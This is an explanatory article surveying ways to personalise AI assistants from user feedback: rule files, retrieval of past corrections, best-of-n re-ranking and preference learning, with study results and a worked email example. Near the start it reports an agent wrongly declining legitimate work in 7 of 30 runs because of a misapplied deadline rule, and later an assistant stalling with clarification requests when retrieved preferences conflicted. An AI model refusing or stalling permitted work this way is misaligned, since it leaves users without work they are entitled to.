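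A model can also follow a rule exactly as written and still produce the wrong result. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had a rule telling agents to stop and ask before starting non-essential work on tools when a deadline was near. In later tests on an old copy of the project, the agent read the current date from the computer's clock, so past deadlines looked imminent, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined the task in 7 of 30 runs.

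Rules enforced by a program can also apply too broadly or too narrowly. A guard in the same project searched commands for forbidden text. It blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a dangerous command, but it missed a dangerous command when another option separated the two words it searched for. So the developer should test a new rule on a few emails it should change and a few it should leave alone before the manager's assistant starts using it.

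### Rules in daily use

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty of Microsoft studied a rule file for four weeks on a platform of more than 35 connected services. Whenever a developer accepted a reviewer's comment about a mistake that could plausibly recur, the team turned the comment into a rule. The file grew from five general rules to 18, plus more than 15 coding standards and a 15-item checklist that the agent ran before submitting its work. Across 11 recorded sessions, none of nine tracked types of error recurred after the team added a rule against it, which the researchers report as zero recurrences in 74 "exposures".

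That total makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Every session after a rule was written counts as an exposure to that error, even if the agent had no opportunity to repeat it. Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly about generating code. The study also had no control group, so we don't know how often the errors would have recurred without the rules. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty acknowledge this and describe the result as observational. Their study does show that a team can keep up the procedure for a month with ordinary tools, and that 6,250 tokens of rules fit easily in the model's input.

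Hassanzadeh Aliabadi lists 118 failures from six weeks of one person's repository of job applications, language study and administrative documents, which three AI tools edited under shared rules. The author responded to 23 failures with a written rule, to 38 with code or configuration, and to 57 by correcting the affected document. The same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not recur in eight. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, often because less than a week had passed since the fix. The known cases probably exaggerate the rate of recurrence, because a single repeat counted against a fix, while success required at least seven days without one.

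The most persistent failures were out-of-date statements in documents. There were 48 of them, 13 recurred, and none met the study's standard for having stopped. Each new automated check removed one narrow form of the problem, but another form appeared within one to nine days. For example, a check that related files changed together missed wrong counts, and a check on counts missed references to scripts that no longer existed.

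Meanwhile, the main rule file grew from 916 words to a peak of 3,543 in two weeks, until the author capped its size. It then shrank, but rules moved into other files that agents loaded when needed. Across all files, the text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 by day 18. A manual clean-up two days later cut it to 11,877, but by day 41 it had grown back to 15,122. Other developers seem to have the same problem. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study of 1,867 repositories in which rule files grew by an average of 226 per cent over their lifetimes, and older instructions were less likely to be deleted.

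Some of that text may no longer have any effect. The author took five past failures and repeated the original tasks in copies of the repository, three times with the fix and three times without it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks. In three of them, the failure never occurred, even without the fix. In the fourth, where the fix was an automated check, the agent left wrong counts in the documentation in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

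Three runs per condition cannot show that a failure is gone for good. The evidence that written rules become obsolete is also weak, because only one of the completed tests removed a written rule and put the agent in the situation the rule was for. It is reasonable to repeat the test after every change of model, since all 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in computation.

### How many rules a model can follow

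In the available measurements, compliance falls little, if at all, as a short list of rules gets longer, even though each rule competes with more text. In Zhou and colleagues' first test, models complied 55.0 per cent of the time when they saw all 29 rules and 54.0 per cent when they saw only the relevant ones. In the main experiment, removing irrelevant rules reduced violations by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a separate experiment with 1,650 coding sessions, in which neither a file's length, the order of its instructions nor conflicts among them had a statistically significant effect on how well agents followed instructions.

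With hundreds of rules, finding the right ones becomes harder. As TellOnce's library grew from 47 rules to 497, the share of relevant rules that it selected fell from 93.3 to 80.0 per cent, and the share of selected rules that were relevant fell from 84.8 to 70.2 per cent. At the larger size, one in five relevant rules never reaches the model, however good it is at following instructions. The manager's assistant is unlikely to have this problem with 20 rules about email. A company that pools the rules of 50 managers could have it quickly, and should at least separate them by user before searching.

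### Why agents can follow rules without doing better work

The results above suggest that rules can change what an agent does, but controlled tests of rule files have found no clear improvement in how many programming tasks agents solve.

In the largest of these tests, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, 2026) gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 software projects whose developers had written such files. In the latest version of the paper, the developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 per cent (p = 0.21) and the cost by up to 19 per cent. Files written by a language model lowered the average success rate by 2 per cent (p = 0.37) and raised the cost by 23 per cent. Both differences in success rate could easily be due to chance.

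The agents generally followed the instructions in the files. They used project-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them, and fewer than 0.05 times when it did not. With a file present, they also ran more tests and read more of the code. Part of the extra cost therefore came from following the instructions. Developers often include descriptions of how the project is organised, but these did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

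*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, with 288 runs on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3 per cent of runs with no instruction file, 55.6 per cent with the whole file in every prompt, and 55.6 per cent with a set of documents to consult when needed. The corresponding rates for OpenAI's Codex were 58.8, 56.9 and 52.9 per cent. The experiment could not have detected a modest benefit, since it had only a 57 per cent chance of detecting even a 30-percentage-point increase in success. On most tasks, an agent also either always passed or always failed, which left little room for instructions to make a difference.

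In one failure Khatri examined, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after the login had failed. Other near misses involved faulty logic or a wrongly connected check. No fact in the files would have solved these problems. One file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt, compared with 3.67 times without any file, and worked faster, but it did not solve more tasks. This comparison covers very few tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory.

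These findings are consistent because following a rule and solving a task are separate outcomes. A project's tests may check whether a login works but not whether the agent explained its decisions or deleted its temporary files. TellOnce's evaluation measured both outcomes in the same runs. On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna's violation rate fell from 99.8 to 34.7 per cent, while its task score barely changed, from 77.4 to 77.2. When TellOnce learned from feedback about how to complete programming tasks, the quality of its first attempts at new tasks rose by less than two points out of 100.

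The guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists both controlled tests as null or conflicting results, and advises developers to measure the effect of rule files and maintain them like any other configuration. The right measure depends on the correction. If the manager complained about length, the developer should count words or the edits she still makes, because a general score for email quality might not change even if the rule fixed the problem.

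### Which corrections suit a rule

Rules work best for conventions that a person can state and a program can check, such as word limits, banned punctuation, required fields and section order. When a model has been given a rule but doesn't follow it, an automatic check can catch the error. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites ContextCov, which turned written instructions into executable checks and raised compliance from 67.0 to 88.3 per cent. RLHF would be an excessive way to enforce a word limit, and it still wouldn't guarantee compliance without a final check.

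A rule cannot supply a skill that the model lacks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository had a written rule to stop agents overestimating how long tasks would take, with one to five minutes given as the normal range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still estimated at least twice the true time in two of three runs, the same as without the rule. Similarly, a rule to consider what the recipient already knows will probably not help an assistant that misjudges this, though better information about the recipient might.

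Taste is also difficult because the manager may recognise an email that sounds like her without being able to say why, and a rule such as "sound natural" leaves the model to guess. To check whether a preference is ready to become a rule, a developer can borrow TellOnce's validation step by writing a few drafts that follow the rule and a few that break it, then asking someone else to sort them using only the rule. If that person sorts them differently, the wording is too vague to enforce, and the emails the manager has already edited will probably guide the model better.

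## Retrieving past corrections

An assistant can learn from the manager's edited emails without anyone stating what they have in common. It keeps the emails and, when she makes a new request, adds the most relevant ones to the model's input. The store can grow to thousands of entries, but the assistant adds only three or five at a time. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes a system from 2022 that stored users' corrections of a model's false beliefs and retrieved them to answer later questions.

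### Finding similar requests

A small language model turns each stored request into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The software then compares the new request's embedding a with each stored embedding b, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / ( |a| × |b| )

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The denominator divides this sum by the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their direction affects the result.

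Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no readable meaning. The simplified store below uses three, which measure how much a request concerns deliveries, money and summaries for the director. The manager makes two new requests. "Ask the supplier for a new delivery date and price" has the embedding (4, 2, 0), and "Summarise the delivery delays for the director" has (4, 0, 2).

| Stored request | Her correction | Embedding | Similarity to the supplier request | Similarity to the director request |
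|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase a supplier about a late delivery | Under 100 words, request first | (4, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Summarise the budget for the director | Keep the background, up to 250 words | (0, 3, 4) | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Remind a customer about an unpaid invoice | State the amount in the first line | (1, 4, 0) | 0.65 | 0.22 |

For the director request and the first entry, the numerator is 4×4 + 0×1 + 2×0 = 16. The vector lengths are √20 ≈ 4.47 and √17 ≈ 4.12, and their product is about 18.4, so the similarity is 16/18.4 ≈ 0.87.

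The search works for the supplier email but picks the wrong entry for the director's summary, because both texts are about late deliveries. The model would then cut the summary to 100 words, although the summary should keep its background. Retrieving the two nearest entries would give the model contradictory length limits. A developer can avoid retrieving the wrong entry by filtering on a recorded field, such as the recipient or the type of text, before comparing embeddings.

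The same comparison can also be used to weight feedback. *FLAIR* (2025), a document search system, gives a past user's vote on a passage more weight when that user's query resembles the current one.

### How CIPHER works

CIPHER, the method that Gao and colleagues built for learning from edits, stores a short description of what each edit suggests about the user. It belongs to a framework called PRELUDE, which assumes that an assistant that knew the user's unstated preference would need the fewest corrections. The language model stays frozen. Each round has six steps:

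1. Embed the new request and find the k most similar past requests.
2. If k is more than one, ask the model to combine their stored descriptions into one short phrase covering what most of them share.
3. Add that phrase to the request and generate a draft.
4. Measure the edit distance between the draft and the user's final version.
5. If the distance exceeds a set tolerance, ask the model what preference would explain the edit. Otherwise, keep the description used in step 3.
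6. Store the description with the request's embedding.

After the manager's first edit, the entry might read "brief, request first, restrained punctuation". Step 5 skips the question after a very small edit because the model would wrongly conclude that the user had no preference. The procedure adds up to three model calls per round.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents from five sources and writing emails from four kinds of notes. Each source had its own hidden preference, such as brief bullet points for summaries of Wikipedia pages or questions and answers for summaries of film reviews. CIPHER's input did not include the document's source. GPT-4 simulated the user. It first judged whether each draft met the preference and edited only those that failed, because it always changed something when asked to edit directly.

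The table shows total editing over 200 rounds, in tokens, averaged over three runs. The last two columns give the tokens each method processed, in thousands. Both retrieval methods used five entries and the MPNET embedding model.

| Method | Editing, summaries | Editing, emails | Tokens processed, summaries | Tokens processed, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 | 150 | 165 |
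| One description inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 | 889 | 863 |
| Retrieved drafts with their revisions | 38,560 | 32,405 | 800 | 1,212 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 | 300 | 209 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 | 167 | 162 |

CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third on summaries. On emails, its best version, which used a different embedding model, BERT, reduced editing by 73 per cent, to 8,391. Using a single description for all summarised documents did worse than no learning, which is good evidence that preferences that vary by context need separate entries. CIPHER still fell far short of a system given the true preference. Its most common failure was inferring too little from an edit, such as missing that the user wanted short sentences.

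Similarity search probably did not produce the large gain on emails. Gao and colleagues checked how often a retrieved entry came from the same source as the current document. This happened 66 to 82 per cent of the time on summaries, depending on the version, but only about 26 per cent of the time on emails, where random selection from four sources would give 25 per cent. The gain may have come from CIPHER storing a description again whenever it leads to little editing, which can spread wording that suits most emails through the store, but the experiment did not test this.

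Small tests with people gave some support for CIPHER. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73 per cent of the pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on retrieved revisions. Three people who edited summaries to fit an assigned preference left 60 per cent of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77 per cent when the system had been given the preference.

A manager who edits ten emails a day would complete 200 rounds in about a month, whereas the training experiments by Misra and colleagues used logs of 10,000 emails. This suggests that retrieval is realistic at the scale of one person's corrections. The two studies don't show which approach is better, because they used different models and simulated users.

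### Descriptions or original texts

In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) criticised PRELUDE as a test. Edit distance varied considerably between drafts written from identical preferences, and it correlated only weakly (−0.43) with how well the system had identified the preference. The preferences also overlapped, since four of the five sets for summaries included "short", "brief" or "concise".

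In their replacement test, PLUME, the simulated user writes her own version independently, so the assistant's draft can't influence it. The assistant is given five examples per user, along with the user's identity and the type of text. A language model scores the results from −2 (contradicts the user's preferences) to +2 (clearly shows them). The averages below cover four models.

| What the model receives | Score |
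|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 |
| CIPHER's description | 0.14 |
| PROSE's description | 1.07 |
| The user's past texts | 1.37 |
| PROSE's description and the past texts | 1.49 |
| The true preferences | 1.83 |

PROSE, the researchers' own method, writes a draft from its current description, compares the draft with the user's text and revises the description, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts and drops any that the user's earlier texts don't support. A version that used PROSE's better-worded prompts but inferred the description in a single step scored 0.74, so the prompts accounted for more than half of the gain over CIPHER. Repeated revision accounted for most of the rest, and dropping unsupported parts added little.

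Past texts worked better than CIPHER's descriptions here, the reverse of Gao and colleagues' result. One likely reason is that PLUME supplies finished texts of the right type, while the earlier test supplied retrieved pairs of drafts and revisions, often of the wrong type. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also had to adapt CIPHER to learn from complete texts instead of edits.

Past texts conveyed structure better, such as the form of a tweet, while PROSE's descriptions conveyed tone better. The descriptions needed about a tenth as many input tokens and are easier for a user to read and change. In a test, 16 participants preferred the two together to past texts alone 69 per cent of the time. A sensible starting point for the manager is therefore two or three of her finished emails plus a short description.

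A description can also lose quantitative detail. *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (2026) reports that giving a frozen model a short written profile of the user worked as well as retrieval for categorizing news articles, but not for predicting the user's product ratings from one to five.

### Learning which entries help

Similarity search treats the entry closest to the request as the most useful. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a selector called PURPLE that is instead trained on the quality of the resulting answers. PURPLE is a contextual bandit, a bandit algorithm whose choice also depends on the current situation.

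Similarity search first narrows a user's history to 20 records. A small network then scores each record, taking into account the request and the other records. There are 1,860,480 ways to choose and order five records out of 20, so PURPLE samples 32 of these orderings for each training example. It picks records one at a time, with probabilities proportional to the scores of the remaining records. With three records scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance of picking the first and then the second is 0.6 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.45.

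The reward is the log-probability that the frozen model assigns to the user's actual response, given the selected records. Training makes selections with above-average rewards more likely. In use, PURPLE selects the five highest-scoring records.

Du and colleagues argue that adding a useful record can make an answer worse. In their example, a user wants a relaxing film for Friday night. One record shows a taste for light comedy, and another shows a search for something light that suits young children. Either could help alone, but together they may add a requirement that doesn't apply that night. The experiments didn't test this directly by adding records one at a time, but they offer indirect evidence. When the network scored each record in isolation, accuracy fell from 66.2 to 61.3 per cent on choosing citations and from 38.2 to 35.0 per cent on tagging films. Scoring records in isolation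 made almost no difference on paraphrasing tweets.

PURPLE's improvement over similarity search was usually small. PURPLE raised film-tagging accuracy from 47.2 to 49.6 per cent with Llama-3-8B, and from 56.6 to 57.0 per cent with the larger Llama-3-70B. People who compared 250 pairs of paraphrased tweets preferred PURPLE's to those of another selection method 57 per cent of the time. PURPLE also needs reference answers from many users and separate training for each task, so it suits a company with a large log better than a single manager. Its records were users' past texts and choices, so it is unclear whether the gains carry over to corrections.

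### Learning from the user's reaction

VARS, from Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, learns for each user which entries to favour, without reference answers. A small model extracts preferences from conversations as pairs of a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". Preferences that always apply go straight into the input, up to a limit of ten. VARS searches for the others and scores each candidate m:

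score(m) = relevance(m) + z · v(m)

A frozen model scores relevance by comparing the request with each stored preference. The vector v(m) is a shortened embedding of entry m, and the vector z represents the user. If two entries have relevance scores of −0.2 and −0.5, and the user's vector adds 0 to the first and 0.4 to the second, their totals are −0.2 and −0.1, so the second ranks higher. The three highest-scoring entries go into the input.

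The user's next message supplies the feedback. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" lower the reward, and "thanks" raises it. A good reaction moves z towards the entries the model saw, and a bad one moves it away. The long-term part of z persists between sessions, while the short-term part resets for each one. If a relevant entry was present and the answer still failed, VARS attributes the failure mainly to the language model and changes z less. In a sensitivity test without this adjustment, the long-term part grew to 5.5 times its normal length.

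Hao and colleagues ran 60 simulated users through 60 sessions each of mathematics and programming. The users had 43 preferences on average. A session timed out if the task was unfinished after ten turns.

| What the assistant uses | Tasks solved (%) | Timeouts (%) | User's tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.3 | 29.2 | 232.9 |
| Full conversation history | 52.4 | 31.4 | 213.7 |
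| Every extracted preference | 50.9 | 33.4 | 226.8 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 52.0 | 44.3 | 188.4 |
| Summaries written after each session | 54.4 | 28.8 | 207.5 |
| VARS | 55.2 | 26.4 | 193.6 |

With ordinary retrieval, the assistant solved fewer tasks than with no memory and timed out far more often. When retrieval returned conflicting preferences, the assistant asked for clarification instead of solving the problem, or tried to satisfy all of them and lost focus. The poor quality of the stored preferences probably contributed to these failures. In a separate test, the extraction model found 97.5 per cent of preferences, but only 37.7 per cent of what it extracted was correct.

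VARS solved about as many tasks as the session summaries did, and the 0.9-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28). VARS reduced timeouts and user effort by statistically significant amounts, though only narrowly for timeouts (p = 0.046, one-sided test).

Hao and colleagues attribute the improvement over ordinary retrieval to the user vectors, because the two systems were otherwise the same. The size of the vectors makes this doubtful. The long-term ones had an average length of only 0.0033 after 60 sessions. If the entries' vectors had a length of about one, as is common for embeddings, the long-term bonus would have been under 0.01, enough to reorder only entries that were almost tied. The short-term vectors carried more weight, but they restarted every session. The result needs replication, preferably with real users, before a developer adds user vectors to a retrieval system.

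### Where retrieval works and where it fails

Retrieval suits preferences that depend on the recipient or the kind of text. It also suits rare cases, because a single stored correction can fully determine the next similar answer, whereas one comparison among thousands has little influence in RLHF. Combining several entries can remove this advantage. If the manager has edited one condolence letter and CIPHER retrieves it with four business emails, the step that keeps what most entries share will probably discard the preferences specific to that letter.

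A nearest-neighbour search returns the closest stored correction even when none is relevant. If a manager has never corrected a condolence letter, the search might return her correction to a supplier note. The developer should set a minimum similarity score, below which the assistant uses only its general instructions or asks her. This threshold has to be tested on her own correction log, because similarity scores differ between embedding models.

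**Stale entries.** Cosine similarity does not depend on an entry's date. If the manager now accepts 150 words, dozens of older entries will still specify 100. Deleting the original correction may not be enough in CIPHER, since later rounds can store the same description again. Each entry should therefore record which correction its description came from, so that withdrawing the correction also removes the copies. Huang, Chen and Yen (2026) report in *PersonaEdit* that retrieval-based personalisation deteriorates over long interactions and works better when combined with direct edits to the model's weights.

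**Contradictory entries.** Two current corrections can conflict because they apply to different situations. Zhou and colleagues address this by storing corrections as rules with an explicit scope. A retrieval system can get part of the benefit by filtering on the scope recorded in the log, then using the newest entry if two still conflict.

In Gao and colleagues' email test, retrieving full drafts and their revisions used more than seven times as many tokens as a baseline with no learning, and it did not reduce the amount of editing. Descriptions use fewer tokens, and storing only the finished email saves the tokens that the rejected draft would take up.

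The model may not follow a correction even when the search retrieves the right one. Hao and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter assistant often treated condition–action pairs as background data, and followed summaries in ordinary sentences more readily. When a draft is bad, a developer should therefore read the model's full input before changing the search. If the relevant correction is already there in plain language, better retrieval won't help.

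## Re-ranking candidate answers

An assistant can have the manager's correction in its input and still fail to follow it in half of its drafts. Re-ranking aims to select one of the drafts that do follow it. The language model stays frozen, but each correction can improve how the system chooses among drafts.

Best-of-n has five steps:

1. Sample n answers to the same request, with enough randomness that they differ.
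2. Discard any that break a rule a program can check, such as a required field.
3. Score the remaining answers.
4. Return the one with the highest score.
5. If the user corrects it, update the score before the next request.

The score can come from a formula with three terms or a reward model with billions of weights. The main drawback is that the system must generate n drafts for every request, whereas most of the work in RLHF happens once, during training.

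### How many candidates to sample

Suppose a fraction p of the model's drafts would satisfy the manager. One draft fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent drafts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the pool contains at least one good draft is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of good drafts (p) | 4 drafts | 16 drafts | 64 drafts | Drafts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
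| 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | 5 |
| 10% | 34% | 81% | over 99% | 29 |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 6% | 2,995 |

Best-of-n needs few drafts when the model often gets the email right, but it is close to useless when the model almost never does. Researchers call the frozen model's chance of producing a right answer its coverage. A developer can improve coverage by adding a rule or a past email to the input. If that raises the chance that a draft is right from 1 to 10 per cent, it helps about as much as sampling ten times as many drafts.

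The average of p over all requests can be misleading. Suppose half the manager's requests have a p of 50 per cent and the other half, perhaps condolence letters and apologies, have a p of 1 per cent. With 64 drafts per request, about 26 per cent of all requests would have no good draft, whereas almost none would if every request had the average p of about 25 per cent. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by averaging 1/p, which gives hard requests more weight. It shows that the chance of missing every optimal answer is at most this average divided by n.

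Selection also moves the system's distribution of answers away from the frozen model's. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, cite a known limit on this movement:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from replacing each draft's score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1. A random draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n drafts has density n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 must all fall below the best one. Integrating that density times its logarithm gives exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, and ties between drafts can only reduce the result.

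The limit is 0.64 for four drafts, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. Doubling n doubles the computation needed for generation but adds at most 0.69 to the divergence. The developer controls the divergence through the penalty β in RLHF and through the pool size in best-of-n. In the earlier example, RLHF with β at 0.5 raised the share of short emails from 10 to 69 per cent. Best-of-n would need 11 drafts per email to match that.

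These calculations assume that the score ranks a good draft first whenever the pool contains one, so the next problem is to build such a score from corrections.

### Updating the score after a correction

Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced coactive learning in 2012 for systems whose users improve an answer without necessarily supplying the best one. The developer describes each answer by a list of numerical features f. The score is w · f, which means multiplying each feature by its weight in the list w and adding the results. After a correction, the system updates the weights:

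w := w + f(corrected) − f(shown)

For the manager, the features could be length in hundreds of words, the number of exclamation marks, and whether the request comes first (1 for yes, 0 for no). Her original edit changed a draft with features (1.8, 2, 0) into one with (0.9, 0, 1). The weights start at zero and become (−0.9, −2, 1). Emails now score higher if they are shorter, have fewer exclamation marks, or put the request first.

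The next day, the model writes three drafts of another email.

| Draft | Words | Exclamation marks | Request first | Score after her edit | Score after she picks C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | No | −1.08 | −1.56 |
| B | 160 | 1 | Yes | −2.44 | −1.08 |
| C | 80 | 1 | Yes | −1.72 | −0.04 |

The assistant ranks A first, but the manager picks C. The difference between C and A is (−0.4, 1, 1), so the weights become (−1.3, −1, 2), and C now ranks first. She evidently tolerates one exclamation mark in a short email that opens with the request, which the assistant couldn't have learned from her first edit alone.

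Exclamation marks had the largest weight after that edit only because of the units. If the developer had measured length in single words, the same edit would have given weights of (−90, −2, 1), and C would have ranked above A from the start. Developers should put features on comparable scales first, for example by dividing each one by its usual variation between drafts.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved a guarantee about regret, the gap in value to the user between the best possible answer and the one the system showed. Assume that her preferences follow fixed weights w*, that no feature list has a length above R as a vector, and that each correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap. After T rounds,

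average regret ≤ 2R|w*| / (α√T)

The proof uses a limit on the length of w to limit the total improvement from corrections. The system shows the highest-scoring answer, so the corrected answer scores no higher under the current weights. Each update therefore adds at most (2R)² to the squared length of w, and after T rounds w is no longer than 2R√T. Each correction also raises w* · w by exactly the improvement in value to the user. Since w* · w cannot exceed |w*| times the length of w, the improvements add up to at most 2R√T|w*|. Dividing by αT gives the bound.

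The bound halves when the number of corrections quadruples. The corrected version only has to be better than the one shown. Partial edits lower α, which slows learning but doesn't leave the permanent error found in Misra and colleagues' analysis of training on target texts.

Best-of-n can break one assumption of the proof, because the manager may write an email that scores higher than anything in the pool. Suppose she deletes the exclamation mark from C. Under the current weights, her version scores 0.96 and C scores −0.04. The weights already ranked the two correctly, but the model hadn't offered a draft like hers. A developer can make this comparison after every edit. If the user's version already scores higher, improving coverage will help more than changing the weights.

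Researchers in robotics use nearly the same update. When a person pushes a robot off its planned path, the robot adds the difference in features between the corrected path and the planned one to its feature weights, scaled by its uncertainty about each weight. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues) points out that one push can have several explanations. A driver who steers a semi-autonomous car away from traffic cones might want to avoid the cones, change lanes or stay near the puddles.

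QuickLAP uses the driver's words to choose among these explanations. A language model identifies which features a remark is about, estimates how their weights should change and rates its confidence. The update then barely changes the weights of other features. If the manager had said "too long" when she made her first edit, and the system had cut the other two changes to a hundredth of their size, the weights would have been (−0.9, −0.02, 0.01). Draft C would then have ranked first without a second correction.

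Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP reduced errors in the learned preferences by more than 70 per cent in simulated driving and robotic manipulation, compared with learning from physical corrections alone or using simpler methods to combine them with words. The simulations had a short list of relevant features. The features of tone are harder to list, so the gain may be smaller for emails, but the manager can state a reason in only a few words.

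### Learning from other users

Three hand-picked features can't capture whether an email sounds like the manager. A reward model can represent much subtler differences, but it has far more weights than her corrections could determine, so training all of them on a few comparisons would mostly fit noise.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns most of how to score answers for a new user from other people. It starts with a pretrained reward model that turns each answer into 4,096 numbers. It then uses comparisons from many users to learn a small set of shared scores and the weights each user gives them. For a new user, the shared scores stay fixed and the system fits only the weights, which are non-negative and add up to one.

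Suppose there are two components that roughly reward brevity and warmth, although learned components have no labels and their meaning may be unclear. Each user's two weights sum to 1, so one number is enough to distinguish the two users in this example. A terse email scores 1.0 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, and a friendly one scores 0.3 and 1.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the manager's total is 0.84 for the terse email and 0.54 for the friendly one. A colleague with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gets totals of 0.44 and 1.14, which reverses the ranking.

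Bose and colleagues tested how often the score predicted which of two answers a new user would prefer, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Data | Comparisons per new user | One shared reward model (%) | LoRe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: people from 75 countries talking to 21 models | about 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, judged by paid workers | 50 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| PersonalLLM: simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 |

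A gain of ten points from about four comparisons is impressive, although LoRe first needed comparisons from 643 other PRISM users. The gain was much smaller on Reddit summaries, where the components came from only 20 workers, who may also have had more similar standards. All these tests measure predictions about existing answers, so they don't show how much better a user would find the answers LoRe selects.

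PReF also represents a user's reward as a mix of shared components. According to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, about ten responses from a user are enough to infer the mix, and human evaluators preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67 per cent of the time.

A written summary of the user can replace the mixing weights. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents PLUS, which trains one model to summarise a user's preferences and past conversations and a reward model to score answers using that summary. The two train together, so the summariser learns to include what helps predict the user's choices. The paper reports reward-model accuracy 11 to 77 per cent better than a standard model shared by all users, and 25 per cent better than the best earlier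 personalised method on new users and topics. GPT-4o's answers beat its default ones 72 per cent of the time when it received the summaries directly.

The manager could read a PLUS summary and correct a mistaken line, which she couldn't do with a list of mixing weights. The same text could go into the model's input as an instruction. But for both PReF and PLUS, someone must first collect preference data from many users and train the shared parts.

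### Choosing what to ask

The assistant can also ask the manager to compare two drafts instead of waiting for her to correct one. It often learns little from a random pair. If both drafts have 90 words and no exclamation marks, it can't use her choice to learn what she prefers about length or exclamation marks.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, which selects more informative pairs of answers from a fixed pool for the user to compare. It represents each answer as a list of features, usually an embedding, and tracks every set of preference weights that is still plausible. Each pair contains the best answer under the current estimate and the answer that could beat it by the most under any of the remaining weights. After the user chooses, UserAlign discards all weights that favor the rejected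 answer. It stops when no remaining weights give any other answer a substantial advantage over the current best.

For example, the manager chose C over A, so −0.4w₁ + w₂ + w₃ must be at least zero. This rules out any weights under which she dislikes one exclamation mark more than she likes 40 fewer words and an early request together. A few well-chosen comparisons can eliminate most of the possible weights.

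UserAlign is fast partly because it assumes that users never choose by mistake, so a careless click can eliminate the right weights. A version that allows for mistakes is guaranteed to find a nearly best answer with high probability, but it needs many more questions. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people have clear and stable preferences during a short session on one task. That is plausible when a user is choosing tonight's dinner, but not over months of email.

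The UserAlign test had 960 paid participants. Half played an assigned character and half followed their own taste. The table shows how often those following their own taste preferred the selected answer to the model's default one.

| Task and number of questions | Random answer, no questions (%) | Random pairs (%) | UserAlign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food suggestions, 5 | 43.8 | 73.3 | 79.2 |
| Food suggestions, 10 | 43.8 | 76.7 | 85.8 |
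| Images, 10 | 42.3 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| Images, 20 | 42.3 | 79.2 | 82.4 |

Asking questions at all made the biggest difference. Ten random pairs raised the win rate for food suggestions by 33 points, and choosing the pairs well added another 9 points. For images, UserAlign's advantage was small enough to be due to chance, since each win rate after questioning has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The advantage was larger (6 to 11 points) in tests where participants were assigned a character, which made their preferences more definite.

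A session took about seven and a half minutes on average, longer than the manager would need to edit an email herself. UserAlign also starts again with each new request. The questions would make more sense asked once, when she first uses the assistant, if the developer saves her answers and uses them to set the initial weights.

Ordinary sampling can produce 20 versions of nearly the same answer, so Pădurean and colleagues sampled only half of each pool of candidate answers that way. For the other half, they had the model list different interests a user might have and write an answer for each. For an email, the list could include different lengths, tones and ways of ordering the content.

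### How much a good score can gain

The most direct evidence on selection comes from Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. They asked whether a frozen model already writes answers that suit a user, and whether existing reward models can identify them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated the answers, using each request and information from the user's history. The nine datasets covered short texts such as headlines, long answers to questions, and explanations of why a product or place would suit someone.

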